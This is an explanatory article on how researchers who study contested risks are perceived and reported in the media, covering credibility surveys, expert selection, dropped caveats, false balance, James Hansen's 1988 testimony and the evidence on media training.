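# How researchers fare in the media when their subject becomes a contested risk

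## What credibility is and how it is measured

Researchers who study a danger sometimes become public voices on it. This has happened to climate scientists, epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic, radiation specialists after nuclear accidents, and the physicists who modelled nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Since 2023 it has been happening to people who study artificial intelligence. The change can take only days when an outbreak or accident puts a small field in the news and journalists look for someone who understands it. A specialist used to addressing colleagues is then explaining the subject to millions of strangers. Often the subject is a contested risk, meaning a possible harm whose size, likelihood or remedy people publicly dispute. The people disputing it may be experts, interested parties or both.

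Most people can't judge the science, so they judge the scientist, with little information. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, point out that most Americans know scientists only from news coverage and popular culture, and that many cannot name a living one. Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, describe credibility as a mental shortcut that people use when deciding whether to accept a policy based on science.

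Credibility here means an audience's judgement that a speaker is competent, honest and well-intentioned. Bhatti and Wald trace the three parts back to Aristotle, who thought a persuasive speaker needed intelligence, character and goodwill. Surveys usually label them competence, integrity and goodwill. Because credibility is separate from being right, audiences can disbelieve a careful researcher or believe a fluent crank. In *Advocacy*, a study of how climate scientists think about political engagement, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) argue that only a scientist's peers can assess whether the work is objective. If they are right, a lay person who rates a scientist as "objective" is reporting an impression, probably formed from tone and affiliation.

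### The nine-item scale

Many credibility experiments use a version of one questionnaire. James McCroskey and Jason Teven published the original in 1999 with eighteen statements, and John Kotcher and colleagues later cut it to nine, three for each of its three parts. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) used the short version with about 1,000 Dutch adults who had just read an article by an invented professor. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that he was expert, competent, intelligent and so on. The credibility score is the average of the nine answers.

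Objectivity is not one of the nine, and leaving it out can change the answer to the question people most want answered. The following example uses made-up numbers for one imaginary reader and two versions of the same article, the second of which ends with a policy recommendation.

| | Items | Findings only | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | expert, competent, intelligent | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 |
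| Integrity | trustworthy, honest, sincere | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Goodwill | sensitive, concerned about society, cares about society | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Credibility | average of the nine | 45 ÷ 9 = 5.0 | 48 ÷ 9 = 5.3 |
| Objectivity | separate rating | 5 | 4 |

The recommendation has raised the scientist's credibility by a third of a point and lowered his perceived objectivity by a full point. Speaking out will therefore seem to have helped or hurt him depending on which figure is reported. If the researchers had counted objectivity as a tenth item, the credibility score would have risen from 5.0 to 5.2, and a three-point fall in objectivity would have erased the gain. The pattern is realistic. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier American and German research in which advocacy somewhat lowered a scientist's perceived objectivity while strengthening the impression that the scientist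 acts in society's interest.

Credibility scores are high and vary little. In the Dutch survey, the four group averages fell between 5.1 and 5.3, which left limited room for the professor's score to rise. Answers to the nine items were also closely correlated (a reliability coefficient of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum). This is usually the reason for averaging them, but it also suggests that people form one general impression of a speaker and apply it to every item.

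Other research teams divide credibility differently, which makes raw scores hard to compare. *No harm in being self-corrective* uses fourteen pairs of opposite adjectives on a six-point scale and merges integrity with goodwill. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which regularly surveys Americans about science, asks whether scientists are competent, are trustworthy and "share my values". Sharing a person's values is a more demanding test than caring about that person, and fewer scientists pass it.

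### Four roles for a scientist in public

How an audience rates a researcher depends partly on what the researcher seems to be trying to do. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles, which he set out at length in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. They are ideal types, and real people move between them.

The pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in what anyone does with them. Pielke suspects that hardly anyone works this way. The science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers without telling them what to prefer; the Swiss website naturalsciences.ch gives the country's COVID-19 taskforce as an example. The issue advocate argues for one option over the others. The honest broker sets out a range of options and what the science implies about each, and leaves the choice to someone else.

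Pielke has a more everyday version, which The Working Waterfront reported from one of his talks. A visitor asks the locals where to eat. The pure scientist hands him the government's guide to healthy eating. The arbiter names three or four places that serve lobster on the water. The advocate sends him to McDonald's, and the visitor begins to wonder whether the advocate owns shares in it. The honest broker gives him a list and lets him pick.

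The suspicion about the shares points to what worries Pielke most, which he calls stealth advocacy: a scientist claims to be reporting facts but is using scientific authority to push a policy. Audiences cannot easily detect this, and they may also miss open advocacy. In one version of his article, the Dutch professor told everyone to get rid of their garden tiles, yet fewer than 40% of that version's readers agreed that his personal views had shaped it. So researchers who choose their role carefully cannot be sure that the audience will recognize it.

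### Four outcomes that people confuse

The question "Did speaking out damage her credibility?" can be about the researcher herself, her field, whether anyone believed her, or what happened to her afterwards, and the answer may differ for each.

The nine-item scale measures trust in the individual, and careful researchers measure trust in the field separately. In the randomised trial *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, about 1,500 participants filled in a 21-item scale on science and scientists in general, then rated the scientist, the study and the information in the specific post they had read. Even "scientists" is too broad a category for some purposes. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises earlier work for treating all scientific occupations as the same, and in Annenberg's 2024 figures 59% of Americans agreed that scientists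 are trustworthy, compared with 54% for climate scientists and 28% for AI scientists.

Trust in an institution can also differ from trust in the people who work there. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026), the share of Americans who trust health recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later. The nearest comparable polling shows no similar fall in trust in scientists. An Annenberg poll in February 2026 also found that Americans have more confidence in the career scientists at federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders (reported in SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders*). People may therefore still listen to a researcher whose institution they distrust.

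An audience can judge a scientist and the scientist's claim differently. The Dutch readers who encountered the advocating professor rated him a little higher on average but were no more inclined overall to green their gardens. A listener can also find a scientist cold or partisan and still believe the forecast.

None of these ratings measure the researcher's own welfare or career. A scientist could gain public trust while receiving threats or losing a promotion. Messling and colleagues separate credibility with the public from credibility with colleagues, and the second matters a great deal to someone whose grants and jobs depend on peer judgement. Experiments on readers cannot measure harassment, so the main evidence for it comes from scientists themselves, as in the survey of those who spoke publicly about COVID-19.

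### What each kind of evidence can show

The survey experiments with invented scientists are the best evidence about cause and effect. Vraga and colleagues showed 808 American adults a short newspaper extract by "Dr Dave Wilson", an invented expert. They randomly assigned each participant to read about the dangers of flu, severe weather, climate change or marijuana, and Wilson proposed no remedy for any of them. His credibility was lower when he wrote about marijuana (by 0.56 points) or climate change (by 0.33) than when he wrote about flu. Because the topics were assigned at random, the topic must have made the difference, so a scientist can be rated less credible merely for raising a contested risk. The differences were small, though, given that individual ratings typically spread about 1.4 points either side of the average, and climate change and severe weather showed no reliable difference.

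These experiments provide less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) again uses Dr Wilson, testing whether his recommendations affected his credibility. He had already appeared in a 2014 experiment in which over 1,200 adults read his biography and a single Facebook post, which one of the researchers describes in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* in The Conversation. All three come from one group at George Mason University in Virginia. The two later papers report the same months of fieldwork, the same four topics and the same programming error (eight buttons under labels running from 1 to 7), so they probably rest on a single survey and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

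The larger worry is that a single extract has little in common with public life. Nobody challenges Dr Wilson, no editor cuts his sentences, he has no past statements for a critic to find, and he appears only once. Van Sebille and colleagues did not follow their readers over time, and they expect that one article would have very little effect weeks or years later. They also suggest that years of repeated exposure might have an effect that one article can't, but nobody has tested this properly. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), the published plan for a much larger American experiment, states that there is currently little evidence on how to strengthen that trust.

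Opinion polls and panels measure how much people trust real scientists and whether that trust is changing. Annenberg's panel re-interviews the same people, so it can detect changes in individuals, not just in the mix of respondents. Polls are weak evidence about causes. When trust falls during a pandemic, a poll alone cannot separate the effect of what scientists said from the effects of school closures or politicians' attacks on scientists. Comparing countries is also difficult because a translated question may not mean quite the same thing everywhere. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Their scale had the same general structure across countries but failed the stricter tests required for average scores to be strictly comparable. Small differences between countries' average scores therefore mean very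 little.

Surveys of scientists reveal the personal harm they suffer, but the respondents are usually self-selected. A researcher who has had death threats has more reason to fill in a questionnaire about abuse than one whose media appearances went well, so such surveys establish what kinds of harm occur but give a poor estimate of how often. In-depth interviews have a similar limit. Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 climate scientists in Britain and the United States, some of them recommended by others. The interviews give a good picture of the reasons scientists offer for and against advocacy, but they can't show how common each reason is.

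Case histories are the only source that follows a researcher through a whole episode. They can establish that something is possible and in what order events happened. But the well-known cases are a badly biased sample, because cases usually become well known when something dramatic happens. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 researchers give interviews and 10 of them suffer a serious public attack. Five of those attacks become famous, along with one of the other 990 researchers, who does the job well for years. Five of the six famous cases are then disasters, although the real rate was one in a hundred. There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers who gave one interview, hated it and never gave another leave no case history, and neither do those who refused every request after seeing what happened to a colleague.

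### How much people trust scientists now

Cologna and colleagues ran the broadest recent survey, questioning 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was moderately high, at 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country had low trust overall. Among the parts of trust, competence scored 4.02, integrity 3.58, goodwill 3.55 and openness to other people's views, which this team counts as a fourth part, 3.33. About 78% of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but 57% thought most scientists were honest and 56% thought most were concerned about people's well-being. Most of the others chose the midpoint, and few took the opposite view.

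Bhatti and Wald found the same ordering among 927 Americans, whom they sorted into five groups by their view of scientists, from "Enthusiasts" to the "Estranged". Every group rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill. This suggests that specialists who repeat their credentials on camera would strengthen the part of their credibility that audiences already accept most readily, when doubts are more often about motive.

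The Pew Research Center ran the newest large American poll on scientists as a group, and Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026) report the results in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* In October 2025, 77% of 5,111 adults were fairly or very confident that scientists act for the good of the public, a measure closer to goodwill than to expertise. The figure was 87% in April 2020, dropped to 73% by October 2023 and has recovered slightly. Scientists still rank level with the military and well above business leaders and elected officials. The decline looks milder over a longer period. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that for fifty years more than 80% of Americans have had at least some confidence in the scientific community, although the share with "a great deal" fell sharply in 2022.

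In the Pew poll, 90% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 65% of Republicans. Republican confidence fell 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, which was nearly all of its decline, and has been fairly steady since. But Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between political orientation and trust in most of the countries they studied, and in some of them right-leaning people trusted scientists more. Their interviews are now more than three years old, however. *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* (Salisbury, October 2026) describes a newer survey of over 140,000 people that points to falling trust in science around the world, with the United States as an exception.

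## How an interview turns research into a news report

In the credibility experiments, readers saw exactly the words the research team had written for its invented scientist. Real researchers' words seldom reach readers unchanged. A reporter decides whom to call and which sentences to keep, an editor shortens the article, and often someone else writes the headline.

In a hypothetical example, a journalist calls to interview an engineer who has studied an old dam. She has concluded that the dam has a 5% to 20% chance of failing within thirty years unless the owner repairs it. Another team puts the chance below 5%. Her finding has a condition, a time horizon and a range, and some qualified people disagree with it.

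### Who gets the call

An engineer interviewed about a dam may not be the leading authority on dams. According to Neresini, Giardullo and colleagues (2023), in *When scientific experts come to be media stars*, newsrooms look for sources who reply quickly, speak concisely, are already in the reporter's contacts and have been in the news before. It also helps if a source suits the outlet's editorial line or balances someone else's view. Affiliation matters because an academic title makes a story more credible.

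Convenience helped make James Hansen the best-known climate scientist of the 1980s. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) recounts how Walter Sullivan, the New York Times's veteran science writer, came to rely on Hansen, who worked at a NASA institute in the same city. In 1981 Hansen sent Sullivan an article a few days before a journal published it, and Sullivan turned it into the newspaper's first front-page story on the greenhouse effect.

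Journalists also like sources who give definite answers. According to the same history, many climate scientists of that period would take a reporter's call but would not give the confident, snappy answers reporters wanted. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites an Irish Sunday newspaper's story that a Nobel prizewinner expected the country's epidemic to burn itself out within two weeks. A modeller who answered "somewhere between two weeks and six months, depending on what people do" would have given the paper a much weaker story.

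Neresini and colleagues studied which scientists appeared in Italian press coverage of the pandemic. They searched eight newspapers from 2020 and 2021 and found 25,550 COVID-19 articles that mentioned at least one scientist. Of the 774 scientists they identified, the top 25 accounted for about half of the coverage. Only two of the 25 were women, and nine held institutional posts. Silvio Brusaferro, spokesman for the government's scientific committee, appeared in 1,031 articles in those two years, more than anyone else, after appearing in only 14 in the decade before the pandemic. Earlier fame helped too. More than a quarter of the 25 were already highly visible, including Roberto Burioni, whom Italians knew from a 2017 fight over compulsory childhood vaccination.

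Scientific standing did not predict who within this group got the most coverage. The team compared each person's share with their h-index, a measure of citations (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers that others have each cited at least 20 times). The correlation was 0.06, effectively zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks because 25 people are too few to rule out a moderate link, and all of them were already among the most covered. The h-index also doesn't measure whether someone is speaking about their own subject, though the lists of names give a rough indication. Two government ministers, one an economist and the other a physicist, were among the 25 in COVID-19 articles generally, but neither was in the top 25 for articles with substantial scientific content.

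British television news used experts sparingly. Morani, Cushion and colleagues (2022), in *Expert voices in the news reporting of the coronavirus pandemic*, examined five evening bulletins over four weeks in April and May 2020. Of the 2,300 sources who spoke in items about the virus, 219 (9.5%) were experts, behind politicians, ordinary citizens and health workers. The experts' fields were broadly relevant. Health or biomedical scientists with no government role made up 63% of them, and another 27% sat on the government's scientific advisory group. Neither the British nor the Italian count measures how well each person's knowledge fitted the journalist's question.

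Some well-qualified people avoid talking to reporters. Jennifer Weeks (2011) asked two nuclear specialists to assess coverage of the Fukushima accident. One of them, Lake Barrett, who had overseen the clean-up after the Three Mile Island accident, noticed that people at nuclear utilities and construction companies were saying little because they didn't want to discredit their organisations. Some of those who knew the equipment best may therefore have been the hardest to interview.

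### Agreeing the terms

Before the engineer says anything of substance, she and the reporter should agree on how he may use it. *How to Talk to Journalists*, a guide by a reporter who covers AI, warns that everything a source says is on the record until the two agree otherwise, so the reporter may print it with the source's name. If the engineer insults the dam's owner and then adds "that was off the record", the reporter may refuse her request and print the insult.

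When a source speaks on background, the reporter can usually publish the information but not the source's name, and identifies the source by a description such as "a researcher at the company". The exact description is worth agreeing on, because a precise one is more convincing to readers but makes the person easier to identify. On deep background, which is rarer, the reporter attributes the information to neither the person nor their organisation. Off the record, the reporter may not publish what the source said, but can take it to other people and publish it if they confirm it. An embargo lets journalists prepare a story about research that is not yet out, but not publish it before a set date and time.

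People use these phrases loosely, so the guide recommends asking the reporter two questions instead: "Whose name will you attach to this?" and "Will you quote me or paraphrase?" The arrangements aren't legally binding, but reporters keep to them because their reputations depend on it. They cover only publication, so a source who wants the conversation itself kept secret must ask for that separately. Experts interviewed about their own field rarely need such arrangements, and the guide advises them to speak on the record.

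### How much control each format leaves

| Format | What the speaker controls | What other people control |
|---|---|---|
| Live broadcast | Every word she says, though she can't take one back | The questions, the introduction and the time |
| Recorded and edited interview | Her answers, and she can ask to repeat one | Which seconds the audience hears |
| Print call | How fully she explains, and what she sends afterwards | Which words to quote, and how to paraphrase the rest |
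| Long podcast | Conditions, objections and her own corrections | The title, and which clips circulate |

Researchers' answers can't be edited on live television, but the presenter can still frame the subject in a way they disagree with. When Barrett went on CNN to discuss the workers inside the Fukushima plant, the interviewer first said that the workers were all going to die, then asked him an only loosely related question. He felt it was a set-up and had to disagree with her politely on air.

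In a recorded interview the speaker can stop and try again, but an editor may cut several minutes of answers to one short clip. Barrett advises reporters to tell technical sources whether they want a 10-second or a 90-second answer. A researcher can also ask. If she knows that only ten seconds will be used, she can include the most important condition in them rather than leave that choice to the editor.

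A phone interview with a print reporter gives a researcher time to check that the reporter has understood. It is best to do this during the call because journalists and editors hate making corrections after publication, as *How to Talk to Journalists* points out. A long podcast gives her the most room, and the German virologist Christian Drosten used one to explain the pandemic at length. But someone can still quote a single sentence out of context.

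### What drops out on the way to the headline

The engineer herself is the first to simplify the finding. When the reporter presses her for a single number, she leaves out the range and says "about one in ten". The reporter quotes her as saying that there is "a one in ten chance this dam fails", and puts the thirty years and the missing repairs in the next sentence. His editor, short of space, cuts the last paragraph, which mentioned the other team. The headline writer, who has room for ten words, writes "Dam has one in ten chance of collapse, expert warns".

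When a headline gives a 10% risk over thirty years but leaves out the period, a reader who sees only the headline could take it as a forecast for the coming year, even though nobody has invented anything. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, so that reader would overestimate the danger nearly thirtyfold.

The other specialist Weeks interviewed, Charles Forsberg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained about a real case of this mistake. Reports from Fukushima often gave radiation levels as multiples of the permitted limit. Regulators set those limits for a lifetime of exposure, so a brief exposure at ten times the limit may matter very little. Forsberg thought comparisons with normal background radiation would have been more useful.

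News reports often leave out the conditions attached to a forecast. In March 2020 the Irish Times reported that modelling by Imperial College London "predicted a massive overload of hospitals and many deaths". The Imperial team had modelled several policies, and the projected number of deaths depended on which one a government adopted. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that Irish news outlets tended to present such models as either optimistic or pessimistic predictions.

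A headline can be wrong even when the article under it is sound. In *Global Warming*, his testimony to Congress in May 1989, Stephen Schneider described the press coverage after government scientists found no net warming in the United States over the twentieth century. Some of the articles were good and quoted scientists explaining that the country covers only a small part of the globe, but many headlines announced that the greenhouse effect had not happened in the United States.

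Schneider, a climate scientist who often appeared in the media, admitted that researchers also drop qualifications on purpose. The American Institute of Physics quotes him on the difficulty of balancing "being effective and being honest". He thought that anyone who wanted media coverage usually had to offer few caveats, and a twenty-second television spot left no time for them. Some of his colleagues were disgusted by scientists who prepared one-liners for the press. But if a researcher refuses to simplify, a reporter who knows less about the subject will do it instead.

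### False balance

The reporter can fairly give the second team equal space if these are the only two groups that have studied the dam. But if forty engineers agree with the first estimate and one does not, an article that quotes one from each side misleads readers about the state of the field, a problem known as false balance.

Climate change is the standard example. According to the American Institute of Physics, journalists looking for a gripping story tended to present every scientific question as a battle between two equal and opposite sides. In the early 1980s, most climate scientists saw themselves as a group with varying degrees of uncertainty. Companies and conservative groups later spent large sums encouraging doubt, and reporters could easily find an opposing quote.

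Schneider's testimony shows how far the public argument had moved from the scientific one. He said virtually all atmospheric scientists accepted that greenhouse gases trap heat. They disagreed about how much gas people would emit, which was uncertain by a factor of about three, and how strongly the climate would respond, which was uncertain by a factor of two to three. Together, these uncertainties explained why assessments gave a range from 1°C to 10°C of warming by the end of the next century. Newspapers could have reported a serious disagreement about how much warming to expect, but readers mostly got an argument about whether there would be any.

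The American Institute of Physics dates the change to around 2005, when American media began reporting clearly that scientists had settled the controversy. This is a historian's judgement rather than a count of articles. If it is roughly right, the correction came about seventeen years after the hot summer of 1988, when most of the public became aware of the subject.

Journalists can also leave out disagreement that matters. Morani and colleagues found that only 61 of the 219 expert appearances on British television included any questioning of the government's decisions, and that one broadcaster, Channel 4, carried half of those 61. Only 5.8% of the independent scientists appeared in stories about the government's response. Outside opinion is scarce in ordinary health reporting too. *Irish Media Coverage of COVID-19 Evidence-Based Research Reports From One National Agency* cites an analysis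 in which only 7.5% of British and 7.0% of Dutch articles about health research contained a new quote from an expert outside the press release. Quoting a second source can make a report better or worse, depending on how many qualified people share that source's view. A researcher can help by telling the reporter how many do.

### James Hansen and the 99 percent

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and a heatwave that took Washington above 100°F (38°C), Hansen testified before a Senate committee. His testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988), made two claims that people have confused ever since. The first was that the warming was a real trend. He had "99 percent confidence" in this because temperatures had risen about 0.4°C above the 1950–1980 average, and he put the probability of a chance warming of that size at about 1%. The second was that the greenhouse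 effect was causing the warming. For this he gave no number, only "a high degree of confidence", because the warming resembled what his climate models predicted.

In *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs, Hansen (2021) explains the calculation. Global temperature typically fluctuates by 0.13°C a year around its thirty-year average. A rise of 0.4°C is about three times as large, and random variation would produce it less than once in a hundred times. This is the probability of seeing such warmth if only chance is at work, which differs from the probability that only chance was at work. The calculation also doesn't identify the cause, since a brighter sun could have produced a real trend too.

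People soon applied the number to the cause of the warming rather than to the trend. The Associated Press's *AP Was There* (2018) reprints that day's report, in which Hansen saw only a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases. Schneider confused the two claims less than a year later while defending Hansen, and RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), written by climate scientists, did the same. It also judges that Hansen was right to claim that greenhouse warming was already detectable, so this particular error did little harm.

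Hansen's remarks about the drought caused more trouble. He had told the senators that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect", and the Associated Press put that point in its opening sentence. The New York Times ran an article that he considers accurate under the headline "Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate". But he recalls that most stories, including those on television news, said he blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. Twenty years later, Craig (2008) repeated the mistake in Columbia University's magazine, describing him as "99 percent certain" that pollution was already warming the earth and "causing droughts and heat waves".

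Hansen caused some of the confusion himself. That morning he had asked a colleague why their model often produced extreme summer heat in the Midwest and Southeast, and he added the explanation to his testimony. The Midwest was then in drought, so listeners could easily connect the two. He later called the passage a mistake because the model was not good enough to support it. After the hearing, he told reporters it was time "to stop waffling so much" and say that the evidence was pretty strong, a line he had prepared for the media. The New York Times quoted it prominently the next day.

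Three days later he tried to correct the record on a Sunday television programme, using two large dice. One represented the climate of 1951–1980, with two red sides for hot summers, two white for average ones and two blue for cool ones. The other represented the end of the century and had four red sides. The chance of a hot summer rose from one in three on the first die to two in three on the second, but a single roll couldn't show which die had been thrown. The dice were a good way to explain a probability, but most of the coverage had already appeared.

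Other climate scientists were divided, and often angry. On the morning of the hearing, before Hansen spoke, a senior NASA scientist said that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have already detected human-made warming. Jerome Namias, then the country's most respected weather forecaster, was furious at the suggestion that the greenhouse effect had contributed to the drought. When a colleague defended Hansen, Namias shook his fist and replied, "I saw him say it on television!" A friend asked Hansen for a written clarification to read out at the National Academy of Sciences. Hansen refused, partly because he feared that news of even a minor flaw would cast doubt on the rest.

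Schneider thought that many of the critics had never seen Hansen's exact words and were reacting to the press version. Later in 1988 Kevin Trenberth and colleagues linked the drought to unusual temperatures in the Pacific, and the press ran headline after headline saying that the greenhouse effect was not to blame. Yet Trenberth's team and Hansen agreed that greenhouse warming could make droughts more likely and that nobody could blame it for a particular one. Schneider called the result "an artificial debate". It obscured the real debate over whether scientists had already detected the greenhouse signal. Schneider thought they would need another decade or two of data to be sure.

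The publicity helped make the greenhouse effect better known. According to Grist's *A climate hero*, 68% of those surveyed in the following months had heard of it, up from 38% in 1981, although the heatwave and seven years of other coverage must account for part of the rise. Hansen found interviews difficult and began passing requests to Schneider and another willing colleague.

Hansen (2024) recounts in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* that a Senate hearing in May 1989 gave him another chance to explain that warming would intensify floods and storms as well as droughts. But the White House budget office had altered his written testimony, and reporters covered the censorship instead. At the hearing, he held up a Christmas tree bulb of about one watt to show how much extra heat greenhouse gases were adding to each square metre of the planet, which is an enormous amount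 over the Earth's whole surface. Some newspapers printed the photograph, and people later told him that viewers had probably wondered why anyone would make such a fuss about a tiny bulb.

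## What media training and preparation change

Hansen prepared a line for reporters before the 1988 Senate hearing, and the New York Times printed it. His remarks about Midwestern summers, which he had added that morning, caused him trouble for years. Media training aims to leave less to the last minute, but many researchers give their first big interview without any. According to the foreword to Tofel's *Engaging with the Press* (2024), a guide from Harvard's school of public health, experts interviewed during the COVID-19 pandemic used impenetrable jargon, sounded certain without good grounds and were unprepared for misinformation.

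### What the training teaches

Courses vary greatly in length. SciLine, an American service that helps scientists and journalists work together, offers a one-hour introduction, according to a listing from Vanderbilt University School of Medicine. Most of the trainers Besley and colleagues (2016) interviewed ran courses that lasted from half a day to a week or more. Much of the usual advice also appears in *How to Talk to Journalists*.

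A researcher first chooses the one to three points she most wants in the story. If she offers ten, the reporter or an editor will choose which ones to use. The engineer from the dam example might say that the dam has a 5% to 20% chance of failing within thirty years, that repairs would reduce that risk, and that another team thinks the risk is lower. She leaves out how her model works unless the reporter asks, even if it took her four years to build.

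Next she needs a comparison. The middle of her range is about one in eight, the chance of tossing three heads in a row, which most people can picture. Russian roulette has similar odds (one in six), but it suggests that the dam could burst at any moment and that somebody is pulling the trigger. Most analogies carry some unwanted meaning, so it helps to try one on a friend outside the field and ask what he took from it.

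She should also decide what she won't discuss, such as an inspection report that belongs to the dam's owner. The guide advises her to say openly that she doesn't want to talk about it if asked, on the grounds that this works better than evading the question. In important interviews a reporter may bluff. He might ask why the owner ignored the report, for instance, without knowing that there is one. He may also rephrase a question she has deflected and ask it again a few minutes later. She can ask him questions too, including what the story's angle is, who else he has spoken to and what they told him.

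Then the engineer rehearses the question she least wants to hear. *Prediction of Communication Effectiveness During Media Skills Training* describes training days that journalists ran for small groups of researchers at a London university in 2017. Each researcher sent in a plain summary of their work and the worst question they could imagine, and the trainers used these to prepare practice interviews. The engineer's worst question might be whether she takes money from the firm that would repair the dam. If she does, she needs to be able to say so calmly, and repeated practice will probably make that easier. A colleague can play the reporter if no trainer is available.

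### Bridging from a question to a key point

Bridging is the technique most likely to annoy a journalist. The speaker deals briefly with the question, then uses a linking phrase to reach one of her prepared points. *How to Talk to Journalists* divides it into four steps: address, bridge, communicate and develop. Suppose a television presenter asks the engineer whether families below the dam should leave tonight. She says no, because nothing in her study points to a failure this week (address). She adds that the study looked at the next thirty years (bridge), that the dam has a 5% to 20% chance of failing in that time if nobody repairs it (communicate), and that most of the danger comes from one corroded gate (develop). The whole answer takes about twenty seconds.

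On live television she may get only those twenty seconds, and she can't send a clarification afterwards. The guide warns that the technique is probably too uncooperative for a typical interview. A print reporter may have half an hour, and he will notice if every answer leads back to the corroded gate.

Journalists also learn to spot media training. Media Helping Media's *How to handle a media-trained interviewee*, by the former BBC and CNN editor David Brewer, teaches reporters to listen for phrases such as "What I can tell you is…" and then ask the same question again. Brewer also advises them to treat a refusal as information and to say on air that the audience will note it. One refusal he cites, "I'm not going to speculate about that", is often the correct answer for a scientist. A researcher who says it should probably explain why the evidence can't settle the question, or she may seem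 to be hiding something.

Interviewers sometimes rebuke evasive guests on air. In *Answers and Evasions*, Clayman (2001) quotes an interviewer who asked the US Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, about petrol taxes and got an answer about the economy in general. The interviewer complained that people like Rubin "do the light fantastic instead of giving us a direct answer". Many viewers would not notice the evasion without such a rebuke.

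*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments, with 1,139 people altogether, on whether listeners notice when a speaker dodges a question. Participants watched or listened to versions of a mock political debate in which the question changed but one speaker's answer, about universal health care, did not. In the first experiment, 88% of those given no special instructions could later pick out the question from four options when it had been about health care, but only 39% could when it had been about illegal drugs. Many thought the speaker had been asked about health care. Among people told to watch for dodges, 69% remembered the drugs question. In a later experiment, keeping the question on the screen during the answer raised the share who remembered it from 39% to 88%.

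In two of the experiments, listeners also rated the speaker from 1 to 6 on trust, likeability, honesty and capability. The averages were as follows.

| What the speaker did | Experiment with 243 people | Experiment with 275 people |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question fluently | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| Fluently answered a similar question instead | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| Answered a very different question (asked about the War on Terror) | 2.75 | not tested |
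| Answered the question with pauses and "um"s | not tested | 2.78 |

Listeners marked the speaker down for a blatant dodge, but they also preferred a smooth answer to the wrong question over a stumbling answer to the right one. Honesty is therefore not enough if the delivery is poor. This is still a poor argument for dodging, because a good interviewer would point out the evasion, and nobody in these debates did. The finding is more useful as a reason for researchers to practise a truthful answer to the worst question until they can deliver it fluently.

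Another study found audiences less forgiving. Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, describes how David Clementson filmed interviews with an actor playing a politician and showed them to 200 students and 200 older Americans. Both groups trusted the man less if he switched topics or gave a terse "no comment". Clementson thought distrust might also make people more likely to notice dodges. In later experiments by Clementson and Wenqing Zhao, summarised in the University of Georgia's *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews*, a politician's own supporters trusted him more after an outlet from the other side accused him of dodging. Few researchers have supporters of that kind. Audiences may also expect straighter answers from scientists than from politicians, in which case dodging would reduce trust in a scientist more, but none of these experiments tested scientists.

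### Whether audiences notice the training

Courses for scientists concentrate on clear explanation and storytelling. For *Science Communication Training in North America*, Dudo, Besley and Yuan (2020) interviewed 32 trainers, who mostly taught scientists who had chosen to attend. The trainers typically helped each scientist refine a message and then expected them to find their own opportunities to use it. This is little help to someone whose subject becomes news overnight. In slides about the interviews, Dudo and Besley remark that the "deficit model" persisted among trainers. This model assumes that people who doubt scientists lack knowledge and will be persuaded by a good explanation. But a clearer explanation won't reassure a viewer who understood every word the engineer said and still suspects her of working for the repair firm.

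Training may not even make scientists noticeably clearer. For *Assessment by Audiences Shows Little Effect of Science Communication Training* (2020), Rubega, Burgio and colleagues taught a fifteen-week course at the University of Connecticut in three successive years. The course took each trainee about 75 hours. Journalism students interviewed every trainee twice on camera and wrote a news story from each interview, and the class then critiqued the recording and the story. The researchers compared 29 trainees, nearly all science graduate students, with 29 untrained students matched as closely as possible for gender, first language, field and experience.

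At the start and end of the semester, trainees and untrained students each had up to three minutes to explain on video how the scientific process works. Each semester, between 400 and 700 undergraduates watched one randomly chosen video each and rated the speaker's clarity, credibility and ability to engage them on a seven-point scale. The trainees' scores rose by only a fifth to a quarter of a point. The untrained students improved almost as much, and the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from zero.

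The instructors, who included a Pulitzer Prize winner and an ornithologist who often speaks to reporters, would have said that most of their trainees had improved significantly. The trainees also rated themselves highly, giving themselves a median of 5.6 out of 7 for clarity, while the audience gave them 4.8. For engaging an audience, they gave themselves 5.4 and the audience gave them 3.4. These comparisons are rough because the two groups answered differently worded questions.

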